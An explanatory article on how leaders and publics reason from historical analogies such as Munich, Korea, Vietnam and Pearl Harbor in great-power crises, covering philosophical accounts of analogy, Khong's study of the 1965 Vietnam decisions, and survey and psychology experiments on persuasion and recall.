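# Reasoning from historical analogies about great-power conflict

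## What is a historical analogy?

A historical analogy is an inference that a present situation, because it resembles a past one in some respects, may resemble it in another. In 2026 the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad argued that the world now resembles the years before 1914 more than it resembles the Cold War. In the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), he explained that he fears today's regional conflicts could merge into a global war, as regional conflicts did in 1914.

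Arguments of this kind are common in foreign policy. Policymakers in a crisis rely on history far more than on economics or political science. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, the foreign-policy analyst James Lindsay lists this among the topics he discussed with Westad. The arguments are usually very short. A minister who calls a proposed settlement "another Munich" leaves the steps of the reasoning unstated, and anyone who wants to judge the reasoning has to spell them out first. Philosophers of science and psychologists have developed a vocabulary for doing this, mostly from examples in physics and astronomy.

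### The form of the inference

In ordinary speech an analogy is often just a claim of likeness. The definition in History News Network's *How To Interpret Historical Analogies* is of this sort: two events separated by time are "similar in essential ways". An analogical argument goes a step further and draws a conclusion from the likeness. Adapted to history, the schema in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) looks like this:

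1. The source case had features P and outcome Q.
2. The target case has features P.
3. So the target case may have outcome Q.

A historical analogy applies a lesson from a past episode, the source case, to a present situation, the target case. When someone calls a crisis "another Munich", the similarity might be that a strong state demands part of a weaker neighbour's land while outside powers urge the neighbour to give way. The lesson is that the strong state takes the land and then demands more.

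Statements 1 and 2 can both be true while 3 is false, so the schema alone does little to show whether an inference is good. John Norton, a philosopher of science, compares two inferences about the moon in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows there that resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth, and he rightly inferred that the moon has mountains. He also saw depressions that resembled the Earth's seas, but it would be wrong to infer that they hold water. The difference between the two inferences depends on a fact about the moon, which the schema does not contain.

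Aristotle illustrated the argument in the *Prior Analytics* with a case of war between neighbouring powers. In his example, the Athenians are considering whether to fight Thebes. The Thebans had fought their own neighbours, the Phocians, and the war had been an evil to them. From that case Aristotle draws the rule that fighting neighbours is an evil, then applies it to Athens and Thebes. The first step is an induction from a single case, and the second is a deduction. On another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, the speaker has assumed the rule all along as a hidden premise, and the Phocian war only illustrates it.

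When President Lyndon Johnson defended a larger war in Vietnam in 1965, he said that Hitler and Munich had taught Americans that "success only feeds the appetite for aggression". This general rule is the middle step in Aristotle's account. If Johnson derived the rule from Munich, it rests on one instance. If he already believed it, Munich illustrated it but added very little evidence, and a critic should ask what else supports it.

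### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

The schema leaves out how the two cases differ. The usual terms for describing these differences come from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes called everything true of both cases the positive analogy, and everything true of one but false of the other the negative analogy. He also distinguished the *known* positive and negative analogy from the *total*, which includes all the similarities and differences that complete knowledge would reveal. A person in the middle of a crisis can reason only from the known similarities and differences.

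In the 1960s Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, named the remaining part the neutral analogy. It consists of the features of the source that are not yet known to hold or fail in the target. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, compares the Earth with the moon to consider whether people live on the moon. Both are spherical (positive), the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none (negative), and the Earth has humans but whether the moon does is unknown (neutral).

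The same layout works for a political comparison. Critics of the Trump administration have argued that letting Russia keep eastern Ukraine would repeat the Allies' mistake over the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler claimed in 1938, and that Russia's assurances of peace deserve no more trust than Germany's did. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* uses this argument as its example of reasoning by historical analogy. With a few of the differences the critics don't mention, the analogy might be laid out as follows.

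| | Source: Munich, 1938 | Target: eastern Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Germany demanded a neighbour's border region | Russia demands a neighbour's border region |
| Positive analogy | Hitler claimed to be protecting German speakers there | Russia claims to be protecting Russian speakers there |
| Negative analogy | Czechoslovakia gave up the region without a fight | Ukraine has fought for the region for years |
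| Negative analogy | No state had nuclear weapons | Russia has nuclear weapons |
| Neutral analogy | Hitler wanted much more than the region | Observers dispute how much more Russia wants |
| Inference | Germany broke its word within six months | Russia may break its word too |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the cases, which run across such a table, horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a single column and connect the features of one case with each other. In most of her examples they are causal. People usually argue about the horizontal relations ("Putin is not Hitler"), but the conclusion depends just as much on the vertical ones, because a feature of 1938 that did not help cause the broken promise gives no reason to expect another broken promise.

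Munich has at least two vertical stories. In one, the concession itself did the damage by convincing Hitler that Britain and France would not fight for Poland either. In the other, Hitler meant to expand regardless of what anyone conceded, and Munich only left Germany better placed to do it. Someone who accepts the first story will see the table's row describing a demand and a concession as a reason to expect trouble. Someone who accepts the second has to look at the neutral row and form a view of Russian aims. So two people could agree on every horizontal entry and still disagree about what to do, and listing more similarities would not bring them closer to agreement.

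The two columns also differ in how much anyone can know. Historians filled in the left one with the help of captured German documents. The right one depends on what current governments choose to reveal, and its last row is always unknown, because it is the outcome that the person drawing the analogy wants to predict.

### Surface and structural similarity

Two cases can be similar in their individual features or in how those features relate to each other. Surface similarity is the first kind, such as a shared name, place or person. If diplomats discuss a peace plan for Ukraine in Munich, which hosts a large security conference every year, the plan has a surface similarity to the 1938 Munich Agreement regardless of its contents.

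Structural similarity is likeness in how the parts of things are related, especially in what causes what. The psychologist Dedre Gentner treats it as central to analogy. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, an analogy holds when the same system of relations applies to two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Physics has the clearest examples. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit look nothing alike, but the same equation describes both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out.

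In Gentner's account, a person reasoning by analogy first lines up the relations that the two cases share, then matches their parts by the role each plays. If the source case has something that belongs to this shared system but is missing from the target, the person carries it over as a "candidate inference". Careful prediction from history works this way. In 1938, a demand, a concession and a second demand formed a connected sequence, so an observer who sees a demand and a concession in the present predicts a second demand.

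Matching countries by role can give a different result from matching them by name. In Westad's comparison, today's Russia has the role Austria-Hungary had in 1914, that of a declining power to which a rising neighbor has tied itself. Russia in 1914 had a different role. Gentner reports that people find a mapping harder when things that do not correspond look alike, and the two Russias are a good example.

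Structural similarity has its own weakness as evidence, because a causal relation in the target is partly a guess, whereas anyone can see surface features. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the canal was "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" by its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and compared it with Hitler's early moves in the 1930s. The seizure of the canal and Hitler's move into the Rhineland have little in common on the surface, but Eden claimed that they shared a structure, in which a first step belonged to a plan that would continue unless somebody stopped it. Eisenhower needed convincing that Nasser had such a plan. Measurement can check that one equation fits both a pendulum and a circuit, but Eden had only his own reading of Nasser's intentions.

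### Suggesting, predicting, persuading

People put the same comparison to quite different uses, and how much likeness they need depends on which one they have in mind.

An analogy can simply suggest a possibility. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He conjectured that it might also kill pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it did, and doctors know the compound as Demerol. The similarity only had to make the idea worth testing. Likewise, the events of 1914 are enough to show that a murder in a Balkan city can put a continent at war within six weeks, which few Europeans thought possible that June. A planner who concludes only that a local crisis *could* spread, and prepares for it, relies on the analogy for a very modest claim.

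Prediction requires much more, since it involves saying how likely the outcome is. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Even if he was right, the added probability may be very small, and one case that ended badly does not show how many similar cases ended well. Scientists can test an analogy by experiment, which statesmen mostly cannot do. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, asked whether pointed metal would attract it too, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." A government that wonders whether a concession will bring peace or a further demand can often find out only by conceding or refusing.

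The remaining use of historical analogies is to persuade others. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Curtis LeMay told President John F. Kennedy that holding off from bombing Cuba was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". LeMay did not say which features of 1938 were present in Cuba or what general rule linked them. In the *Topics*, a handbook for debaters, Aristotle advises winning agreement by means of likeness, because an opponent will grant it more readily when the general principle is left unstated. He means an argument that moves straight from one case to the other, without the explicit rule of the Theban example. A single loaded word leaves even more unstated and works more like a metaphor, which evokes likenesses without listing them. Bartha distinguishes metaphor from analogy by this open-endedness.

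Speakers can easily mix these uses, for example by presenting a comparison as a forecast and, when challenged, claiming only to have raised a possibility. Readers should hold the speaker to the conclusion needed to justify the proposed action. Showing that something could happen again may be enough to justify a contingency plan, but justifying a war requires a much stronger conclusion.

### The usual source cases

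Most analogies in debates about great-power conflict come from a few episodes. The oldest is the Peloponnesian War of 431–404 BC between Athens and Sparta, which Sparta won. The Athenian historian Thucydides traced the war to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Modern writers have based the "Thucydides Trap" on his explanation, claiming that war often results when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

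The July Crisis was the period between 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary in Sarajevo, and the outbreak of the First World War. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Russia, Germany, France and Britain were all at war. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland because they hoped to avoid another such war. Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March and invaded Poland in September 1939.

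The Cold War lasted from the late 1940s to 1991. The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026) describes it as a struggle over ideology in which the United States headed one bloc and the Soviet Union the other, and contrasts it with today's competition among several powers. The two countries never fought each other in open war, but they armed and backed opposing sides in many other wars. In June 1950, communist North Korea invaded the South. An American-led force under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back and pushed into the North. China then entered the war, and the fighting stopped in 1953 close to where it had begun.

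In 1954 Vietnamese communist forces besieged and captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in north-western Vietnam, and France gave up its colonies in Indochina soon afterwards. The United States then began defending South Vietnam, sent combat troops in 1965 and withdrew them in 1973. North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. In 1965 Vietnam was the target of analogies, with Korea and Dien Bien Phu as rival sources. Forty years later, opponents of the American war in Iraq used Vietnam as a source.

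## Do analogies shape what leaders decide, or only justify it?

President Johnson had already decided to send more troops to Vietnam when he told reporters on 28 July 1965 what Munich had taught the United States. We cannot tell from his words alone whether Munich helped him reach the decision or whether he picked it afterwards because his audience would recognise it. If leaders do reason from past cases, choosing better cases could improve their decisions, but if they decide on other grounds and look for a precedent later, correcting the precedent will change only how they justify the policy.

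### The sceptical view

Sceptics think that ideology, domestic politics or military interest settles the policy and that leaders then choose a precedent to justify it. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had served in Kennedy's White House, described the past as a grab bag with a prize for everybody. There have been so many wars, truces and conferences that a leader can always find one that supports fighting or waiting, whichever he already prefers.

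Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argued that politicians have used historical analogies to justify their positions far more since the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Supporters of the invasion of Iraq likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler, opponents likened the war to Vietnam, and he thought both sides chose their comparison because it was politically useful. Mumford grants that Eden did much the same during the Suez crisis, so he is describing a difference of degree, which is hard to measure from examples.

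His account of George W. Bush's administration also complicates the sceptical view. At a National Security Council meeting the day after the attacks, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the quick victory in the 1991 Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He thought of Vietnam instead, because he expected a long fight and wanted the public to expect one too. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, also thought of Vietnam, because he saw no coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had learned from Vietnam never to pause the bombing. These men were talking among themselves, so they were not using Vietnam only to win over voters. But they took three different lessons from the same war, and a sceptic would suspect that each man's preference came before his lesson.

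European leaders' speeches about Ukraine leave the same doubt. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Historical analogies, traumatic past and responses to the war in Ukraine* (2024), Irena Kalhousová, Eugene Finkel and Jiří Kocián found that German, Polish and Czech leaders explained their responses through different national traumas, among them the Second World War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Each country's past may have shaped its policy, but the speeches would also fit if each leader already had a policy and chose the trauma that voters at home would feel most strongly.

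People close to government tend to think that analogies matter. Jeffrey Record argues in a paper for the US Air University on the Munich and Vietnam analogies that such reasoning has played a significant part in American foreign policy since 1945. Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, said in a 2018 lecture that historical reasoning was the dominant method of real policymakers. But insiders may be mistaken about what influenced their decisions, so their accounts don't settle the question.

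The sceptical view makes testable predictions. If analogies only justify decisions, officials would use them mainly in public and after the choice, and would drop an analogy once somebody showed that it fits badly. The details of the source case would have no particular connection with the details of the policy.

### Khong's six tasks

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong set out to answer the sceptics with evidence from the Vietnam War. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, drew on interviews with senior officials and on documents that the government had recently declassified. He accepts that leaders use analogies to justify policies. He argues that they also use them beforehand, to process information and compare options, and he lists six tasks for which a policymaker may use an analogy:

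1. to define the situation, by likening an unfamiliar event to a familiar one;
2. to assess the stakes;
3. to find a policy, usually the one that worked in the source case or the opposite of the one that failed;
4. to predict how likely an option is to succeed;
5. to judge whether an option is morally right;
6. to see what dangers come with an option.

An official may perform several of these tasks at once. Someone who calls the fighting in Vietnam "another Korea" classifies it as an invasion and adopts a view of what is at stake and what to do. The last three tasks matter most for Khong's reply to the sceptics because they help officials choose between options. An analogy that made every forceful policy look equally good could explain why a government fought, but not why it fought the way it did.

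He worked out what a given source case would imply on each of the six points and which of the available options those implications supported. He then compared that result with what the government chose. Because a match could be a coincidence, he also traced the discussions in the documents to see whether officials drew those implications while they were still choosing.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

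In late 1964, communist insurgents were winning the war in South Vietnam with men and supplies from North Vietnam. An official working group gave Johnson three options. Option A was to continue aid, advisers and occasional reprisals. Option B was to bomb the North heavily from the start. Option C was to begin with light bombing and increase it gradually, while remaining open to talks. Johnson chose a course close to Option C, and regular bombing of the North began in March 1965.

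The bombing did not stop the insurgents, and in July Johnson presented five options to the National Security Council. The United States could use its strategic bombers to force the enemy to submit. It could withdraw, or keep its forces at their present level. It could ask Congress for a great deal of money and the authority to call up the reserves. Or it could give the commanders the men they said they needed without putting the country on a war footing. Johnson chose the last option and announced that troop numbers would rise from 75,000 to 125,000 almost at once.

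Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu had very different implications for these choices. Arranged by Khong's six tasks, they look roughly like this.

| Task | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist state is attacking its neighbour | An aggressor is testing whether others will resist | Nationalists are fighting a foreign army |
| Stakes | Very high: other communist attacks may follow | Extremely high: a world war may follow | Lower: France left and recovered |
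| Policy | Send American forces | Make no concessions and resist early | Cut losses and negotiate |
| Chance of success | Good: South Korea survived | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right: it defends a victim of attack | Right: yielding would be shameful | Doubtful: the outsider resembles a colonial ruler |
| Dangers | China may enter the war | The danger lies in yielding | A long war that the public at home stops supporting |

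Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was the leading advocate of the Korean analogy. He had run the State Department's Far Eastern bureau for most of the first two years of the Korean War, and he saw North Vietnam's support for the insurgents in South Vietnam as aggression across a border, as in 1950. Johnson agreed, and both men believed the United States had met this kind of attack before and saved the country under attack.

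At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, used Munich to warn against leaving Vietnam. He said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

George Ball, Rusk's deputy, expected the Americans to fight the same enemy as the French on the same ground, and to lose as they had. He had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s and had watched its ministers insist that victory was near. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, rejected the analogy in a memorandum to Johnson on 30 June 1965. He argued that France had fought a colonial war with a divided public and unstable governments at home, whereas the United States was helping an independent state at its request and still had the support of the American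 public.

Khong's explanation of why Johnson chose gradual escalation in Vietnam depends on the dangers associated with each analogy. Munich was a reason not to withdraw, but it gave Johnson no reason to hold back. An official who thought only of Munich could have supported heavy bombing at least as easily as light bombing. Dien Bien Phu was a reason to withdraw. Korea was a reason to fight but also a reason for restraint, because the American advance into North Korea in 1950 had brought China into the war. Gradual escalation suited someone who wanted to save South Vietnam, as the United States had saved South Korea, without provoking China to intervene.

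A remark President Johnson made the next day, 22 July, supports this reading. He asked his military chiefs whether a large American force would bring China and the Soviet Union into the war. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, did not think they would come in. The president replied that "MacArthur didn't think they would come in either", meaning General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Korea. He was using Korea in private, for Khong's sixth task, to resist advice that he found too confident. Some details of the policy also fit the lesson. American troops did not invade the North, and American pilots at first bombed only its southern part and later had to keep clear of a strip along the Chinese border.

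Some rival explanations do nearly as well. The doctrine of containment, which committed the United States to stopping the spread of communism, explains why Johnson did not leave Vietnam but not why he escalated slowly. Fear of China explains the slow escalation, and Johnson had reasons besides Korea to fear China. It had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and in the spring of 1965 its leaders sent warnings through other governments. Khong can reply that memories of Korea made those warnings credible. In 1950 American officials had dismissed a similar Chinese warning, sent through India's ambassador in Beijing, and regretted it within weeks.

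Domestic politics is a stronger rival explanation, particularly for the July decision. Johnson was steering a large programme of social legislation through Congress, and a call-up of reserves with a war budget would have put it at risk. But the reason he gave the National Security Council was that a dramatic mobilisation would let Hanoi ask China and the Soviet Union for more help. Both considerations favoured a quiet escalation, so we can't tell from the choice alone which mattered more. Concern for the legislation explains the February decision to bomb lightly rather than heavily less well, since heavier bombing did not require reservists.

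### What private records can and cannot show

Records of closed meetings refute the simplest sceptical claim, that leaders use analogies only to justify decisions to the public after making them. Officials cited Korea, Munich and the French war in Indochina in those meetings, both before and after decisions were final. Korea was also a poor choice for winning public support, because that war had been very unpopular and had ended in stalemate after more than 36,000 American deaths. Munich would have been more persuasive, and Johnson chose it for his press conference.

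The documents also show that Rusk kept using the Korean analogy after Ball attacked it. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum listing the differences between South Vietnam and South Korea. The United Nations had authorised the defence of Korea, and many countries had sent troops. South Korea had a stable government and a people willing to fight, while South Vietnam had gone through a series of coups and its people were tired after twenty years of war. North Korea had openly sent an army across the border, but North Vietnam was slowly infiltrating men into a conflict that many governments regarded as a civil war. Ball was in effect filling in the negative analogy, and most of his entries concerned conditions that had made the Korean intervention succeed.

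Khong takes the officials' persistence with the Korean analogy as a sign that it shaped their thinking, since people often keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. But a sceptic would expect the same behaviour from officials who were defending a policy and trying to please the president. Telling the two explanations apart would require an official who changed his mind about the policy because he changed his mind about Korea, and the Johnson administration offers no clear example.

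People also use analogies to persuade in closed meetings, as Lodge did when he spoke about Munich on 21 July in front of Johnson, Ball and the military chiefs. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had learned by cable four days earlier that Johnson already intended to approve the troop increase, and several historians have concluded that the meetings of that week were largely for show. If they are right, the most vivid use of Munich in the records came too late to affect the decision. This objection applies less to the Korea analogy, because Rusk had been using it for years.

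Minutes also leave out motives that nobody voiced. McGeorge Bundy later noted that Johnson's "unspoken object" in avoiding a dramatic mobilisation had been to protect his legislative programme. Interviews can recover some of these motives, but Khong's interviewees were looking back about twenty years later on a war their side had lost. "We thought it was another Korea" is a more comfortable explanation than "we were afraid of looking weak before an election", though it may also be true.

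The records therefore make it very likely that Johnson and Rusk thought about Vietnam by comparing it with Korea, and fairly likely that the comparison affected how they fought in Vietnam. The records can't show what they would have done if the Korean War had never happened. Rusk's beliefs about communist aggression came partly from his experience of that war, so it is hard to imagine him holding them without the analogy.

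### October 1962: Pearl Harbor and the guns of August

The Cuban missile crisis offers better evidence on timing, because Kennedy secretly taped most of the White House meetings. On 16 October 1962 he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers, a group later known as ExComm, spent the following days deciding between an air strike and a naval blockade, and also considered an invasion. LeMay's remark about Munich comes from these discussions, as does a comparison that worked against him.

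During the first day's talks Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, passed a note that read "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor". Tojo was Japan's prime minister when it attacked the American fleet there without warning in December 1941. Two days later Ball argued on tape that a strike without warning would be like Pearl Harbor and was the kind of conduct one expected of the Soviet Union. On 19 October, when several advisers were urging an air strike, Robert Kennedy told them that the memory of Pearl Harbor would make a strike very difficult for the president and that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had favoured the strike and later recalled that this argument changed his mind.

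The political scientist Dominic Tierney, whose article on the crisis has "Pearl Harbor in Reverse" in its title, distinguishes moral analogies like this one from strategic ones. In Mumford's account, strategic analogies shape the policy response, while moral analogies concern the ethics of possible decisions. Ball and Robert Kennedy were arguing that it would be wrong for the United States to play Japan's part, rather than predicting that an air strike would fail.

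Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who took part in the meetings, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was false. Japan had struck a country with which it was still negotiating, whereas President Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow in September against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. Robert Kennedy's conduct is another reason for caution, because he evidently did not start out firmly opposed to trickery. On the evening of 16 October, some hours after he first heard of the missiles, he wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for action, and he mentioned sinking the *Maine* again, referring to the American warship whose explosion in Havana harbour in 1898 had helped start a war with Spain.

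On 22 October, Kennedy said that he had found a quick strike tempting and had given it up only the day before, after talking to the air force general who would have commanded it. The general could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Kennedy concluded that a strike would leave the United States with all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor without having finished the job. The Pearl Harbor comparison probably counted against the strike in his decision, but nobody can say whether he would have accepted those difficulties if the general had promised success.

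As with Korea, the analogy matches a detail of the policy. The Pearl Harbor analogy was an argument against a surprise attack, and Kennedy announced the blockade on television before it took effect. He also kept an air strike available for later, when the Soviet Union would have been warned.

The evidence that 1914 shaped Kennedy's decisions is thinner than the evidence for Pearl Harbor, which comes up repeatedly in tapes and notes from the week itself, in arguments about a specific choice. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's 1962 account of how the First World War began, and had urged the people around him to read it. In *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published in 1969, after his death, Robert Kennedy recalled his brother saying during the crisis that he would not follow a course that would let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. Robert had a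 reputation to protect, though, and his account does not tie the remark to any particular option. Tuchman's book may have made Kennedy more alert to the danger that governments would misread one another, and on 27 October he did decline to retaliate at once after a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. But a president facing nuclear war had other reasons to be careful.

When Kennedy addressed the public, he said that the 1930s had taught a clear lesson about unchecked aggression, and he used neither of these cases. A historian with only the speech would have concluded that Kennedy was reasoning from Munich and missed the analogy recorded on the tapes. The sceptics have a stronger case about public analogies like this one than about private ones.

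### Do analogies persuade the public?

Leaders who have already made a decision can use analogies to win support for it, and researchers can study this use by experiment. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments on a total of 4,444 American adults. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. Some respondents, chosen at random, also read that the president had justified the response with a historical analogy, while in the comparison group the president gave no justification. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale whether the president had chosen the best strategy.

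The first experiment covered two crises with China, and the second covered a humanitarian crisis in Myanmar and a nuclear crisis with Iran. The third was about Taiwan again. The gains in the table below are adjusted for respondents' party, age, education and similar traits.

| Crisis in 2030 | President's choice | Analogy | Gain on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan (first experiment) | Strong military response | Munich | 0.21 |
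| China builds a military base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban missile crisis | 0.17 |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War | 0.30 |
| Iran is close to a nuclear bomb | Limited strike, no regime change | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero |
| China invades Taiwan (third experiment) | Strong military response | Munich | 0.34 |

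The gain averaged about 0.2 points across the three experiments. With the answers reduced to two categories, the share of respondents who thought the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. The gain did not vary consistently with respondents' hawkishness, age or knowledge of foreign policy. It was generally similar for Democrats and Republicans, although the Bosnian analogy moved Republicans less.

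The Iranian case probably failed because the president used Vietnam and the Philippines to argue against regime change, which he had already ruled out. Neither war gave respondents a reason to favour the limited strike he ordered. By contrast, a Munich analogy for defending Taiwan supports what the president is doing.

The researchers also asked about beliefs that might explain the effect, and three of these resemble tasks on Khong's list. Analogies raised the share of respondents who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points and the share who thought its benefits exceeded its costs by 5.8 points. The share who saw a moral obligation to act rose by 4.6 points, but only the Munich analogy clearly had this effect. The largest change was a 14.2-point increase in how likely respondents were to consider the president competent, intelligent and knowledgeable about history. This benefit is not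 on Khong's list, which covers tasks involved in understanding a crisis, and a leader could gain it from an analogy that played no part in the decision. In the first experiment, however, respondents who rated the president higher on these qualities were no more willing to approve of the president or support re-election.

Because almost any reason may sound better than none, the third experiment added two groups that heard other justifications. In one, the president relied on a gut feeling that China had expansionist goals and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests. In the other, the president attributed the same judgement to experts at the Defense and State Departments. The Munich analogy convinced more people than the gut feeling did, but there was no distinguishable difference between the analogy and the expert judgement. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for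 Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the published version of the work, adds that these other justifications affect opinion through much the same beliefs as analogies do.

The finding is a problem for the view that leaders use analogies only to sell their policies, since a president could get as much support by citing advisers. Blair and colleagues suggest two reasons why leaders use analogies anyway. Leaders may wrongly believe that analogies persuade better than other arguments. Or, as Khong's work implies, they may use analogies in public because they have already used them to think. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

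The effects of analogies are harder to test in real crises, because people already have opinions about those crises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky addressed a series of foreign parliaments by video link, invoking episodes from each country's past. The Conversation's *Your past is my present* argued that the speeches built international support, in part by arousing empathy for Ukrainians. Menon, Abramson, Dulay and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* with simultaneous survey experiments in four of the countries. They showed respondents excerpts from the speech to their own country and measured their emotional reactions and support for aid to Ukraine.

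| Country | Source case in the speech | Emotional reaction | More support for aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Second World War | Yes | No |
| United States | Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes | No |
| Germany | Holocaust | Yes | No |
| Israel | Holocaust | Yes | Yes |

The emotions matched the content of each speech, yet only Israelis became more willing to help. The speech in Germany also drew on the Holocaust, so the choice of analogy cannot by itself explain the Israeli result. A warm reception cannot explain it either, because several Israeli politicians had objected to the comparison as a distortion of the Holocaust. Menon and colleagues point out that Israelis considered their country's help to Ukraine insufficient. Appeals may work best where people already feel their government is doing too little, although one country out of four is weak evidence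 for a general rule.

The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. The Americans in the imaginary crises had only a short text and a president's reasons to go on, and they answered a question about a decision that somebody had already made. Zelensky's audiences had heard about a real war for some time, and many had made the comparison with Hitler on their own. Political Violence at Glance's *How Historical Analogies Woke Up the West* reports that Google searches such as "Putin Hitler" and "Invasion of Poland" jumped in the week of the invasion. An experiment measures only the effect of one more exposure, so it would miss any effect that had already taken place. It would also miss the effect of long repetition, since one survey excerpt is a weak substitute for hearing Russian state media every evening. According to *Unpacking "Historical Analogies" in International Relations*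 (2025), those media go beyond likening the present war to the Second World War and present it as a repetition or continuation of that war.

Neither study isolated the effect of how well an analogy fits the crisis. The Zelensky experiments used a different source case in each country, so fit changed along with the audience, the language and the political situation. Blair and colleagues varied how familiar an analogy was and whether it recalled a success or a failure. More than half of their respondents knew nothing about the Philippine–American War, against fewer than 7 percent for Vietnam, but neither war moved opinion on the main question, so the comparison is weak evidence about familiarity. The Iranian case suggests that an analogy has to support the president's chosen policy, but an analogy can do that and still have almost nothing in common with the crisis.

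A direct test would keep the crisis and the president's decision the same and change only the past event used as the analogy. One group might read about an invasion with similar causes, and another about one that shared only a place name or a date. If both groups became equally confident in the president, leaders would gain no extra public confidence by choosing their analogies carefully. Blair and colleagues leave this test to future work and ask journalists to examine the comparisons that leaders make.

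## Why do some past cases come to mind and not others?

Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into stages, of which recall and mapping matter most here. In recall, the present situation reminds a person of a past case. In mapping, the person works out which people, countries and events in the two cases correspond. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, concluded from earlier research that surface similarity has the most influence on recall, while people pay more attention to structure during mapping. If so, an official can reason carefully from a case that came to mind because of a superficial resemblance.

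### Irrelevant cues in an invented crisis

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether details with no bearing on a crisis could change what people want to do about it. In an experiment in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), American political science students read about an imaginary dictatorship threatening a small democratic neighbour and recommended a response for the United States. The threat was the same for everyone, but Gilovich varied the other details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, both recalling the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, both recalling Vietnam.

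Students who read the version of the crisis with echoes of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than the other students did, although how a refugee travels has no bearing on whether to send troops. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war, however, so the cues seem to have changed their advice without any deliberate comparison.

Gilovich's result warrants some caution because psychologists have since failed to reproduce many findings about the influence of subtle cues. His students also read only a short text and had nothing at stake, whereas officials in a real crisis have far more information, which may outweigh a suggestive name or place.

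### The general and the tumour

Stronger evidence about recall comes from experiments unrelated to foreign policy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students at the University of Michigan how a doctor who could not operate might destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they reach full strength only where they meet. Karl Duncker, the German psychologist who devised the problem, found that only 2 of 42 people reached this answer, both with prompting.

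Some of the Michigan students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but each has mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups, sends them down different roads, and has them arrive together. Fortresses and tumours look nothing alike, but the two problems have nearly the same structure. The table gives the share of students who solved the tumour problem under different conditions, including partial solutions.

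| What the students had | Students | Found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story among two unrelated ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story among two unrelated ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The story alone, after ten minutes' work on the problem, no hint | 20 | 35% |

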